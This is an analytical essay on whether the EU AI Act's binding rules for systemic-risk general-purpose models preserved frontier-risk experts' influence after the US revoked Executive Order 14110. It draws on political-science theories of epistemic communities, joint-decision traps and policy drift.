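# Whether EU law preserved frontier-risk experts' influence while US executive policy was reversed

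## What frontier-risk experts had won by January 2025

In 2023 and 2024, the European Union and the United States adopted their first rules for the most capable AI models. The EU put its rules in the AI Act, a regulation that binds companies in every member state. President Joe Biden issued the American rules in Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without anyone else's approval. Frontier-risk experts were among those who had pressed for such rules. They are researchers and advocates who want governments to address severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems.

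Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Act's rules for the same class of models are still law in December 2026, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them. This difference has several possible explanations. Binding law may be harder to undo than an order, Europe may be going through the same decline more slowly, or events such as new AI capabilities and accidents may matter more than the form a rule takes. Judging between these explanations first requires establishing what the experts had gained in the US and the EU before the order was rescinded, and how much of that was due to them.

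### Frontier-risk experts as an epistemic community

Political scientists call a group of experts who shape policy through their knowledge an "epistemic community". Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. Members can come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for deciding what counts as valid knowledge, and a common policy project.

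In Haas's account, experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interests are, let alone how to pursue them, so they turn to people who can explain causes and likely consequences. Often they do this only after a crisis or shock, because institutions otherwise follow habit. The experts then help define the problem and narrow the options. If they also gain positions inside ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the shock. Haas also recognized that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they already wanted, or to share the blame.

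Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to new evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, the scientists who studied whales were an epistemic community, but industry managers and environmental campaigners were not.

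Frontier-risk experts meet much of this definition. They share a value (preventing catastrophe), a causal belief (that danger grows with a model's general capability, whatever its intended use) and a policy project (getting developers to test, secure and report on their strongest models). They disagree about remedies. In 2021 researchers at Cambridge and Valencia broadly welcomed the Commission's draft AI Act but cautioned that regulation is not always the best tool for longer-term problems. Two years later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wanted outside assessors to examine general-purpose systems. Such disputes do not disqualify a community, since Haas expected intense internal debate.

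These experts have a weaker claim to a shared standard of valid knowledge. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed the limits of their results. One person did the coding, and with so few papers the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie attributes part of the difficulty to the subject, because researchers have to show that a catastrophic failure will not happen and cannot ethically run the test that would settle the question. This makes Haas's withdrawal test hard to apply, since it is unclear which finding would oblige these experts to leave the debate.

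FLI's research grants and industry ties also give outsiders a reason to discount the experts' claim to neutrality, although they don't show that money altered any finding. According to Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, FLI works closely with leading AI developers when it prepares its policy positions, and it funds research through recurring grants. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced a $25 million programme in the same season that FLI sent its first comments on the AI Act to Brussels. An organisation that lobbies, consults the companies it wants to regulate and pays for research is partly an interest group in Haas's sense.

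So frontier-risk experts fit the concept of an epistemic community only loosely, because they are a research community with an advocacy coalition around it. The concept may still apply. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the subject had covered only groups of scientists, although Haas's own definition is broader.

### Four meanings of influence

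People who talk about these experts gaining or losing influence may mean different things. One is the content of the rules, meaning the definitions, thresholds and duties in a law or an order. Another is institutions, meaning the public bodies that work on severe AI risks, with their staff, budgets and powers. A third is access, or whose advice officials seek and act on. The last is conduct, or what developers do that they otherwise would not have done, such as running an extra test, delaying a release or reporting an accident.

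These can change independently. A statute can stay unchanged while the office that enforces it loses its staff, and companies can keep submitting their models for testing after a president cancels an order. Haas's theory links two of them, since experts who settle into permanent institutions should keep their access for longer. Influence on conduct is the hardest to establish, because a developer that runs a test under a new rule might have run it anyway.

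### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where the national governments sit, each decide on their own amendments. Negotiators from the three bodies then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 set obligations according to how AI was used. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) gives the example of a system that screens job applicants, which would face strict obligations, and a spam filter, which would not. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that the draft relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which helped determine whether the system counted as high-risk. A model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions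 has no single intended purpose, so the draft had no clear place for it.

Frontier-risk experts noticed this within months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, asked legislators to consider all the uses of a general-purpose system, on the ground that later systems would outgrow GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), from Cambridge and Valencia, raised a legal problem in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal*. If a company trained a general language model further for decisions in a court or a hospital, the draft did not make clear whether that company or the original developer had to meet the requirements, and each might hold the other responsible. They urged the Commission to deal with the question "now, before these systems become more dominant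 in the market".

The Council took up the question first. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing its meetings, circulated a text with an article on general-purpose AI. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) objected in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the article still failed to address the harms such systems cause. France pressed the matter during its term in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should carry some obligations. A brief by Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, described the treatment of these systems as increasingly contentious and their definition as unresolved. The brief is dated 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

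ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Accounts differ on how much it changed in Brussels. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. Uuk, who works for FLI and helped to shape these provisions, says that the gap was already known and that ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore. Uuk has an interest in this version, but documents from 2021 and 2022 support its chronology. Both accounts can be right, since the analysis existed before ChatGPT became popular and its popularity created the demand for that analysis. This sequence broadly fits Haas's model.

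Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, with separate duties for providers of "foundation models", large models on which others build their products. The governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed this approach in the autumn trilogues, and the dispute peaked in November 2023. Gstrein and colleagues also count Spain among the opponents, and describe general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects of the negotiation. The parties reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May.

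The compromise dropped Parliament's term and kept a single category, the general-purpose AI model, defined as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of these models must draw up technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models have to do only the last two. A second, stricter set of rules covers models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed, and these rules most clearly reflect the concerns of frontier-risk experts.

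### What Articles 51 and 55 require

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes it as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

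*Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, gives two ways for a model to fall into this class. Either the model has "high-impact capabilities", as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises it.

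Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the article also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less. The article therefore directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary, through delegated acts, which let the Commission adjust specified parts of a law without a new legislative procedure.

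*Article 55* sets out four duties for the provider of such a model. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and the hardware behind it against cyberattack. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which was still unfinished in January 2025.

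The Act describes the risks mostly in its preamble, whose numbered paragraphs, called recitals, guide how the articles are read but create no duties themselves. The risks listed in the European Commission's *Recital 110* include lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same list includes bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy.

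The recital refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the same words from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the British AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The recital credits "international approaches" for its list, and the summit took place five weeks before the December deal, so the declaration is the likely source. Frontier-risk language therefore seems to have reached the AI Act partly through the British summit.

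### The American order and the AI Safety Institute

The most far-reaching part of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was a reporting duty. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful "dual-use" models, meaning models with both civilian and dangerous uses. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their adversarial tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. Congress had passed no AI law that could have supported the duty.

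Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This was ten times the European figure, so a model could fall under the EU presumption but not the American duty. The order also required the Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). The provisional test was a training run above 10^26 operations on a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, such a run takes about eleven and a half days, while a run of 10^25 operations takes a little over one day.

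Much of the rest of the order's text on severe risks consisted of tasks for agencies, with deadlines. Within 180 days the Secretary of Homeland Security had to evaluate how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommend ways to oversee models that posed this risk. The Secretary of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The order listed AI laboratories and "third-party model evaluators" among those officials were to consult for the weapons evaluation, which gave some frontier-risk experts formal access to the process.

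Frontier-risk experts had also gained an institution, the US AI Safety Institute. The government announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It began work in February 2024 under the executive order, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Araujo and colleagues reported that it had around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, compared with about £100 million for its British counterpart. The institute had no regulatory powers and mainly tested models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological misuse.

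In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to evaluate them. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding and were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

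By January 2025, the American gains were ahead of the European ones in one respect. The US government had a testing body, and two of the leading companies had promised it early access to new models. In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models would not apply until 2 August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them for a year after that. Europe had the stronger rules and, in the AI Office, an institution with a much broader mandate. But on conduct, the meaning of influence that matters most for safety, only the United States had an arrangement in operation. Because both companies had agreed to it voluntarily, it may not have changed what they released.

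### How far the gains belonged to frontier-risk experts

People with different worries asked for many of the same things, which makes it difficult to read this history as a victory for one group. During the legislative process, the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, published a brief with experts from the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere, and more than 50 individuals and institutions signed it. The signatories were concerned about harm that AI systems were already causing, and they argued that general-purpose AI must not be exempt from the Act. They said companies should answer for the data and design choices they make when developing a model, because the firms that later build on it lack the means to correct its faults. They also wanted to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

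The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made almost the same case about disclaimers in July 2023. The two camps sometimes worked together. Kris Shrishak, who wrote the 2022 article on general-purpose systems with FLI's Risto Uuk, was a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. FLI also argued from an existing harm as well as future catastrophe. According to a *Literature note on Future of Life*, its 2021 paper cited GPT-3's tendency to complete sentences about Muslims with words for violence. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) borrowed an argument from ALLAI, another advocacy group, about the burden on companies and users further down the chain. That argument appeals on economic grounds to anyone who wants to protect small European firms from the liabilities of large American ones, whatever they think about catastrophe.

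FLI's detailed requests are a better test because they can be compared with the final law. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set them out in July 2023, five months before the deal.

| What FLI asked for in July 2023 | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|
| One category that includes foundation models and generative systems | One category of general-purpose model, with a stricter layer for systemic risk |
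| Assessment of general-purpose systems by an outside body | Evaluation by the provider itself; Article 55 has no requirement for an outside assessor |
| Checks by providers on who their customers are and how they use the system | No such duty in Article 55 |
| An AI Office in the form of a new EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| Rules in the law itself, without waiting for later implementing acts | Main duties in the law, with much of the detail in a later Code of Practice |

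FLI's results were mixed. It lost on the two requests that would have constrained developers most, which were for outside assessment and customer checks. In the paper, Brakel and Uuk did not ask for the layer that frontier-risk experts now value most. They preferred the Council's approach, which put general-purpose systems in one class, and warned that separating foundation models from other general-purpose systems would distort the market. Uuk later traced the layered structure to Parliament's text and the trilogues. A capability threshold does not contradict FLI's position, because it is a different kind of split from the one FLI opposed, but the paper is not evidence that FLI drafted Article 51.

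The content of the two layers is better evidence of who shaped what. The duties on all providers, which include documentation and a summary of training content, are close to what AI Now and its co-signatories wanted. Those signatories were wary of relying on evaluations and warned that writing narrow testing methods into law could turn compliance into box-ticking. Article 55 nevertheless lists standardised evaluation and adversarial testing first among its duties, and also requires providers to protect the model against theft and attack. These are the priorities of people who worry about dangerous capabilities. Recital 110 includes both camps' concerns, but it mentions self-replicating models and loss of control because frontier-risk experts had spent years describing them.

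Haas's contributors tried to isolate the effect of experts by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. No such comparison exists for the AI Act, because both camps, the downstream companies and the shock of ChatGPT all influenced it at once. The Act would probably have had some rules for general-purpose models without the frontier-risk experts, since the member states had agreed on obligations by the end of 2022 and civil-society groups with other priorities were also demanding them. Without the experts, the Act would have been much less likely to include a separate regime for systemic risk, with a computing threshold and a duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

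In the United States, the order also reflected the concerns of several groups. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers alongside risks to national security. The AI Safety Institute was the gain most recognisably the frontier-risk experts' own on either side of the Atlantic. It followed a model that the British government had developed around the Bletchley summit, and Araujo and colleagues report that critics faulted institutes of this type for neglecting fairness and bias. Congress had passed no law to establish the institute.

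## The view that binding law preserved the European gains

The frontier-risk experts' gains rested on an executive order and voluntary agreements in the United States, and on a regulation, the AI Act, in Europe. On one view, this difference explains most of what happened after January 2025. Donald Trump could revoke the order on his own, but removing the AI Act's duties for the most capable models would require the agreement of the Commission, the Parliament and most national governments. Political scientists call making a policy hard to undo in this way "entrenchment".

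The argument combines points made by people who write about AI policy with points made by political scientists who were studying other subjects, and no single author makes all of it.

### A law built to adapt

Uuk argues that the AI Act avo, ided the problem critics usually raise about binding law in a fast-moving field, which is that it soon becomes obsolete because legislatures are slow to amend it. The negotiators, who had already revised the draft to cover general-purpose models, deliberately left detailed obligations out of the Act. They told the AI Office to convene a Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft. The Code lets the EU update what it expects of companies, as Uuk puts it, "without reopening the law".

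Uuk also emphasises the institutions around the Act. By July 2026 the AI Office had more than 125 employees, including a unit that looks for systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats. The Commission had also recruited the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, who are not allowed to have ties to AI providers. They advise on which models to classify as posing systemic risk and how to evaluate them. In Haas's theory, such posts help experts keep their influence. But not everyone on the panel is a frontier-risk expert, and most members come from academia, public research and civil society in general.

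Uuk was answering critics of the EU and did not compare the Act with the American order. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, comes closer to that comparison. It contrasts the binding AI Act with the broad, non-binding principles that other governments and international bodies have issued, and it counts the revocation of Biden's order as part of a hands-off American approach. It argues that governments and companies racing for leadership in AI pay less attention to safety, so rules that already bind them matter more than they would if competition were weaker.

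The institute also criticizes the Act. It checked the text against nine ways of deliberately misusing AI and found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. For biological and chemical weapons, it found only the general duties that Article 55 places on providers of models with systemic risk. This is a weakness in the Act, and it means that without Article 55 the Act would contain very little about one of the dangers that most concern frontier-risk experts.

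Neither Uuk nor the institute claims that the European rules survived because they were law. Supporting that claim requires comparing what it takes to undo an EU law with what it takes to undo a US executive policy.

### What it takes to repeal Article 55

If several governments wanted to abolish Article 55 and its four duties, they could not introduce a bill themselves, because only the Commission can propose a change to a regulation of this kind. Parliament and the Council can each ask the Commission for a proposal, but it may decline if it gives its reasons.

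If the Commission did propose it, the repeal would need a majority in Parliament. In the Council, it would need the votes of at least 55 per cent of member states, or 15 of the 27, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any 13 states could therefore block the repeal by voting against it or abstaining, as could a smaller group of at least four states that together had more than 35 per cent of the population.

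In autumn 2023, France, Germany and Italy, which together have nearly half of the EU's population, opposed separate duties for foundation models. Even if all three wanted to repeal Article 55 and the Commission had proposed it, they would still need the support of 12 more governments, representing nearly a fifth of the population.

The procedure is demanding, but it need not be slow. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the final text (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) is dated 8 July.

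### What it takes to revoke an executive order

A president can revoke an executive order with one signature. According to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change earlier orders, revocation ends an order's legal force, while an amendment changes the order but leaves it in force. Presidents can also "supersede" an order, a term they use loosely for changes ranging from trivial to near-total. Revocation is usually the easiest way to make a large change, because drafting new text requires bargaining between the White House and the agencies. New presidents use it early. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017.

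If an agency has issued a binding regulation under an executive order, the regulation stays in force after the order is revoked, until the agency repeals it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires the agency to publish the proposed repeal, invite public comment and give reasons for its decision. Opponents can then sue, and a court can strike down a repeal that the agency has not properly justified. An agency can withdraw a rule it has only proposed without going through this procedure, and it can usually drop studies, internal instructions and non-binding guidance in the same way. On severe risks, Executive Order 14110 had mostly asked for evaluations, studies and recommendations, so its revocation left few binding rules for agencies to repeal.

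If Congress had put the order's reporting duty into a statute, Trump would have needed both chambers to pass a repeal. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The argument is therefore about the kind of rule each side adopted, and an American statute would have had some of the same protection as the AI Act.

### How long executive orders last

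Most executive orders are never revoked, which seems at first to count against this view. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) examines why some orders last longer than others, using data from 1937 to 2013 and survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long something lasts and what affects the risk that it will end. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, presidents revoked about 25 per cent of the orders, and the risk of revocation was higher when a president of the other party was in office. The risk was 20 per cent lower for orders issued under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least part of Congress, because such orders tend to be more moderate. It was 30 per cent lower for orders that relied on a recent statute and 24 per cent lower for those on foreign policy.

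Executive Order 14110 had the first of these protections, since Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it. It probably lacked the second, because its reporting duty relied on a law from 1950. And the next president came from the other party.

Some of these results are fragile. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked the data and found errors, including 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. After they corrected the errors, the estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which other factors they included in the model. The effect of disagreement between the president who issued an order and the one in office was the most robust. This finding matters most here because it describes what happened in January 2025.

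In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee offered evidence that points the other way. They counted 4,244 orders from Harry Truman's presidency through Obama's, of which later presidents had reversed only 508, or 12 per cent. Presidents who took over from the other party reversed an average of 7.8 orders a year, only slightly more than the 7.1 reversed by those who followed a president of their own party. *Between Two Fires* reports that a much higher share, 31 per cent, of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were later revoked. The gap is probably due in part to Pfiffner and Lee counting only reversals by a president's successors.

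Pfiffner and Lee also suggested why the average is a poor guide to an order like Biden's. Most orders are routine and administrative, and successors have little reason to revoke them, but orders that set policy on a contested subject can change with each president. Jimmy Carter replaced Richard Nixon's order on government secrecy, Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's, and Clinton replaced Reagan's. Revocations can be routine too. A single order that Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for more than 360 of the roughly 1,600 revocations in Lowande and Poznansky's data, and the White House described all the orders it revoked as obsolete or inactive.

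Lowande and Poznansky add that presidents are less likely to revoke orders with consequences that are hard to reverse, such as a transfer of public land. They did not include in this group orders that set up task forces or delegate duties to officials. Executive Order 14110 consisted largely of tasks for officials, so it had little of this protection.

These studies all compare executive orders with one another, and none measures how much longer a statute would have lasted in the same circumstances. Thrower has written elsewhere that executive orders "are not as durable as laws or regulations". The procedures described above support this expert judgement, but it is not a finding of the 2017 study.

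### The joint-decision trap

The explanation depends on both how many people must agree and what happens when they don't. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) studied this in the European Community (later the EU) and West German federalism. In both, the central authority could not act without the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of the member governments.

Scharpf pointed out that governments remain free to go their own way if they fail to agree on a common policy, but once they have adopted one and none can easily leave the system, it stays in force until they agree to change it. Under a unanimity rule, a single government that prefers the policy to the alternatives can therefore keep it in place.

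Scharpf saw the difficulty of changing a policy as a defect, because a policy that stays the same becomes less and less suited to its purpose as circumstances change. His main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy, which supported farm prices far above world levels. Consumers paid higher prices, and taxpayers also paid to subsidise, store and dispose of the surpluses. By the 1980s almost everyone considered the policy a failure, yet even a limited reform in 1984 required the threat of a British exit and the prospect of the policy's bankruptcy.

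A single government cannot protect Article 55 in this way, because the Council can amend the AI Act by a qualified majority. In a later paper, *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule*, Scharpf argued that the trap persists under these rules. The commissioners and the national governments generally look for consensus even where a majority would be enough, and the EU's members have become more diverse as it has grown. He also acknowledged that EU legislators often get around deadlock, for example by trading concessions in a package deal. Article 55 could be vulnerable to such a deal, because governments that would not repeal it on its own might give it up for something they wanted more.

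The trap may be the best argument for the view that legal form matters. Trump's revocation left the United States with no general federal rule for the most capable models, and disagreement in Congress made it harder to replace the order with a statute. In the EU, disagreement would leave Article 55 in place. Deadlock therefore helps frontier-risk experts in the EU while hurting them in the United States, and would do so even if European politicians cared no more about severe AI risks than American ones. But the trap explains Article 55's survival only if someone with the power to start a repeal would otherwise have done so.

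The trap also makes the rules harder to strengthen. The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, argued in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that providers should not be left to evaluate their own models. It wanted compulsory outside evaluation before development and before release, close to what the Future of Life Institute had requested without success in 2023. Adding that duty would take the same majorities as repealing Article 55, and France, Germany and Italy could block it with the support of one more government.

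### What the Commission can change alone

The AI Act provides a way around this rigidity by letting the Commission change some provisions through delegated acts. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations and add to the benchmarks and indicators that help identify the most capable models. Under other articles, it can change the criteria for designating individual models and the list of documents that providers must prepare. It cannot use a delegated act to change the duties in Article 55.

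The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, after which it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the power expires. Either can also withdraw the power at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

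Under this procedure, opponents of a change must gather a majority to block it. The EU treaties allow Parliament to block a delegated act only with a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. To block one, the Council needs at least 72 per cent of the member states, or 20 of them, with 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states with a large enough combined population can stop a repeal of Article 55, but 20 would have to object in the Council to stop the Commission from raising the threshold.

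If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, the Act would no longer presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations posed systemic risk. Article 55 would be unchanged, but it might apply to fewer companies. The Commission's discretion is limited, because Article 51(3) ties changes in the threshold to technical progress, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul a delegated act that exceeds the power delegated to the Commission. The Commission could still designate a model below the new threshold as posing systemic risk.

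The Commission could also use this power to strengthen the rules by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. The power makes the regime more adaptable than a statute with a fixed number, as Uuk's argument requires, but also easier to weaken than the text of Article 55.

The Code of Practice is even further from the legislators' control. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states are represented, confirmed that the Code was adequate, but Parliament and the Council did not vote on its text. The difficulty of amending the law protects the regime less when more of its substance is in documents that officials can revise without reopening the law, a tension that Uuk does not discuss.

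### Rules that nobody enforces

A government may still be able to ignore a rule it cannot repeal. The Centre for Future Generations warned in 2024 that the AI Act could become a "paper tiger" because its rules were unclear and the authorities lacked the capacity to enforce them. It thought the AI Office looked like a rebranding of existing Commission units, and noted that private companies offered up to ten times the Office's pay for technical roles. Two years later, Uuk reported that the Office had more than 125 staff, which suggests that it has become much more than a rebranding. But the total does not show how many of them have worked with the most capable models.

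The EU has left binding rules unenforced before. Scharpf's later paper describes how the Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker, its president from 2014 to 2019, postponed enforcing the EU's limits on budget deficits against member states in economic and political distress. The limits were hard to change formally, so the Commission used its discretion to soften them. This example counts against the view that binding law protects a policy, because it suggests that a rule's rigidity can encourage officials not to enforce it. A Commission that found Article 55 inconvenient could avoid a public fight over repeal by not opening any cases. The result would be policy drift, in which a rule loses its effect while its text stays the same.

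The amendment procedure therefore protects only the first of the four kinds of influence, the content of the rules. The institutions are less secure. Uuk credits the Act with setting up the AI Office, but the Commission created the Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act was adopted, and manages its staff. Experts have access through the Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office to a risk but cannot make it act. Companies' conduct depends on whether they expect the Commission to use the enforcement powers it has had since August 2026.

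Uuk accepts much of this, and writes that the Act's effectiveness will depend on the EU's capacity and political willingness to enforce difficult decisions. But even without enforcement, a company that neglects its duties under Article 55 is breaking the law, and it cannot be sure that the next Commission will be as passive as the current one. In the US, Executive Order 14110 no longer required developers to report anything after it was revoked on 20 January 2025.

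## The view that Europe is declining more slowly

American policy on severe AI risks changed in a single day in January 2025. On another view, European politicians have been moving in the same direction since late 2024, and the AI Act only makes the change slower and harder to see. Without repealing Article 55, opponents can postpone duties, persuade officials to interpret them narrowly, keep the AI Office short of staff, or leave the computing threshold unchanged until it no longer identifies the most dangerous models. The frontier-risk experts' text would then remain in the law but no longer serve most of its purpose.

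### Who holds this view

Digital-rights campaigners come closest to holding this view, though they are mainly worried about a different part of the AI Act. In June 2026 nine organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International, objected to the Digital Omnibus on AI. They set out their joint position in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups. They described a pattern behind the Omnibus in which companies call a safeguard a burden, ask for "targeted" simplification, and then press for delays, exemptions and weaker oversight. If this works whenever powerful actors complain, the groups argued, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". EDRi's shorter statement, *AI Omnibus deal*, warned that the EU's digital laws would remain "permanently open to pressure".

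Most of the losses EDRi lists affect the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in policing, education or medical devices. They include later deadlines, a less informative public register and an exemption for machinery. None of the main outcomes in its summary concerns Article 55. One of the nine groups, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), also acknowledged in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that legislators had rejected some of the most dangerous changes.

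Laura Caroli's account supports the view on politics but contradicts it on the law, at least up to May 2026. She was a lead negotiator of the AI Act and advised Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, according to Bracy in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, described industry's pressure on the negotiators as "relentless" and expected a coming revision of EU data-protection law to be more disruptive. But she concluded that the AI Act's core obligations had not changed in substance.

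All of them are about the AI Act as a whole or about high-risk systems. Extending their argument to the systemic-risk regime requires explaining how a law can weaken when nobody repeals it.

### How a law can fade without a repeal

The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed such an account from the American welfare state. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) argues that many welfare programmes stayed in place but came to protect people from a smaller share of the risks they faced, which Hacker called policy drift. These programmes dated from a time when the main threat to a family was that the father would lose his job, and since then jobs had become less secure and divorce more common. Most scholars had concluded that, since the programmes still existed, they had survived the conservative governments of the 1980s and 1990s. Hacker replied that these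 scholars had studied the rules and neglected the effects.

Drift can be accidental, but Hacker argued that opponents of a policy often encourage it. A little-noticed clause in a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits stopped states from regulating health plans that employers financed themselves. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which let them escape state rules and share less risk with other firms. After that, they only had to prevent Congress from revising the clause, which was much easier than passing a new law.

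Hacker distinguished drift from three other ways a policy can change. The type of change depends on how hard it is to pass new legislation and how much discretion the existing policy gives the people who carry it out.

| Type of change | When Hacker expects it | What it could mean for the systemic-risk regime |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | New legislation is hard to pass, and the policy leaves little room for reinterpretation | The threshold and the number of enforcement staff stay the same while models change |
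| Conversion | New legislation is hard to pass, and the policy leaves a lot of room | Officials or companies interpret "systemic risk" more narrowly |
| Layering | New legislation is possible, but the old policy is hard to reinterpret or remove | A later law creates an easier set of rules alongside Article 55 |
| Revision | New legislation is possible, and the old policy has weak defenders | Parliament and the Council rewrite or repeal Article 55 |

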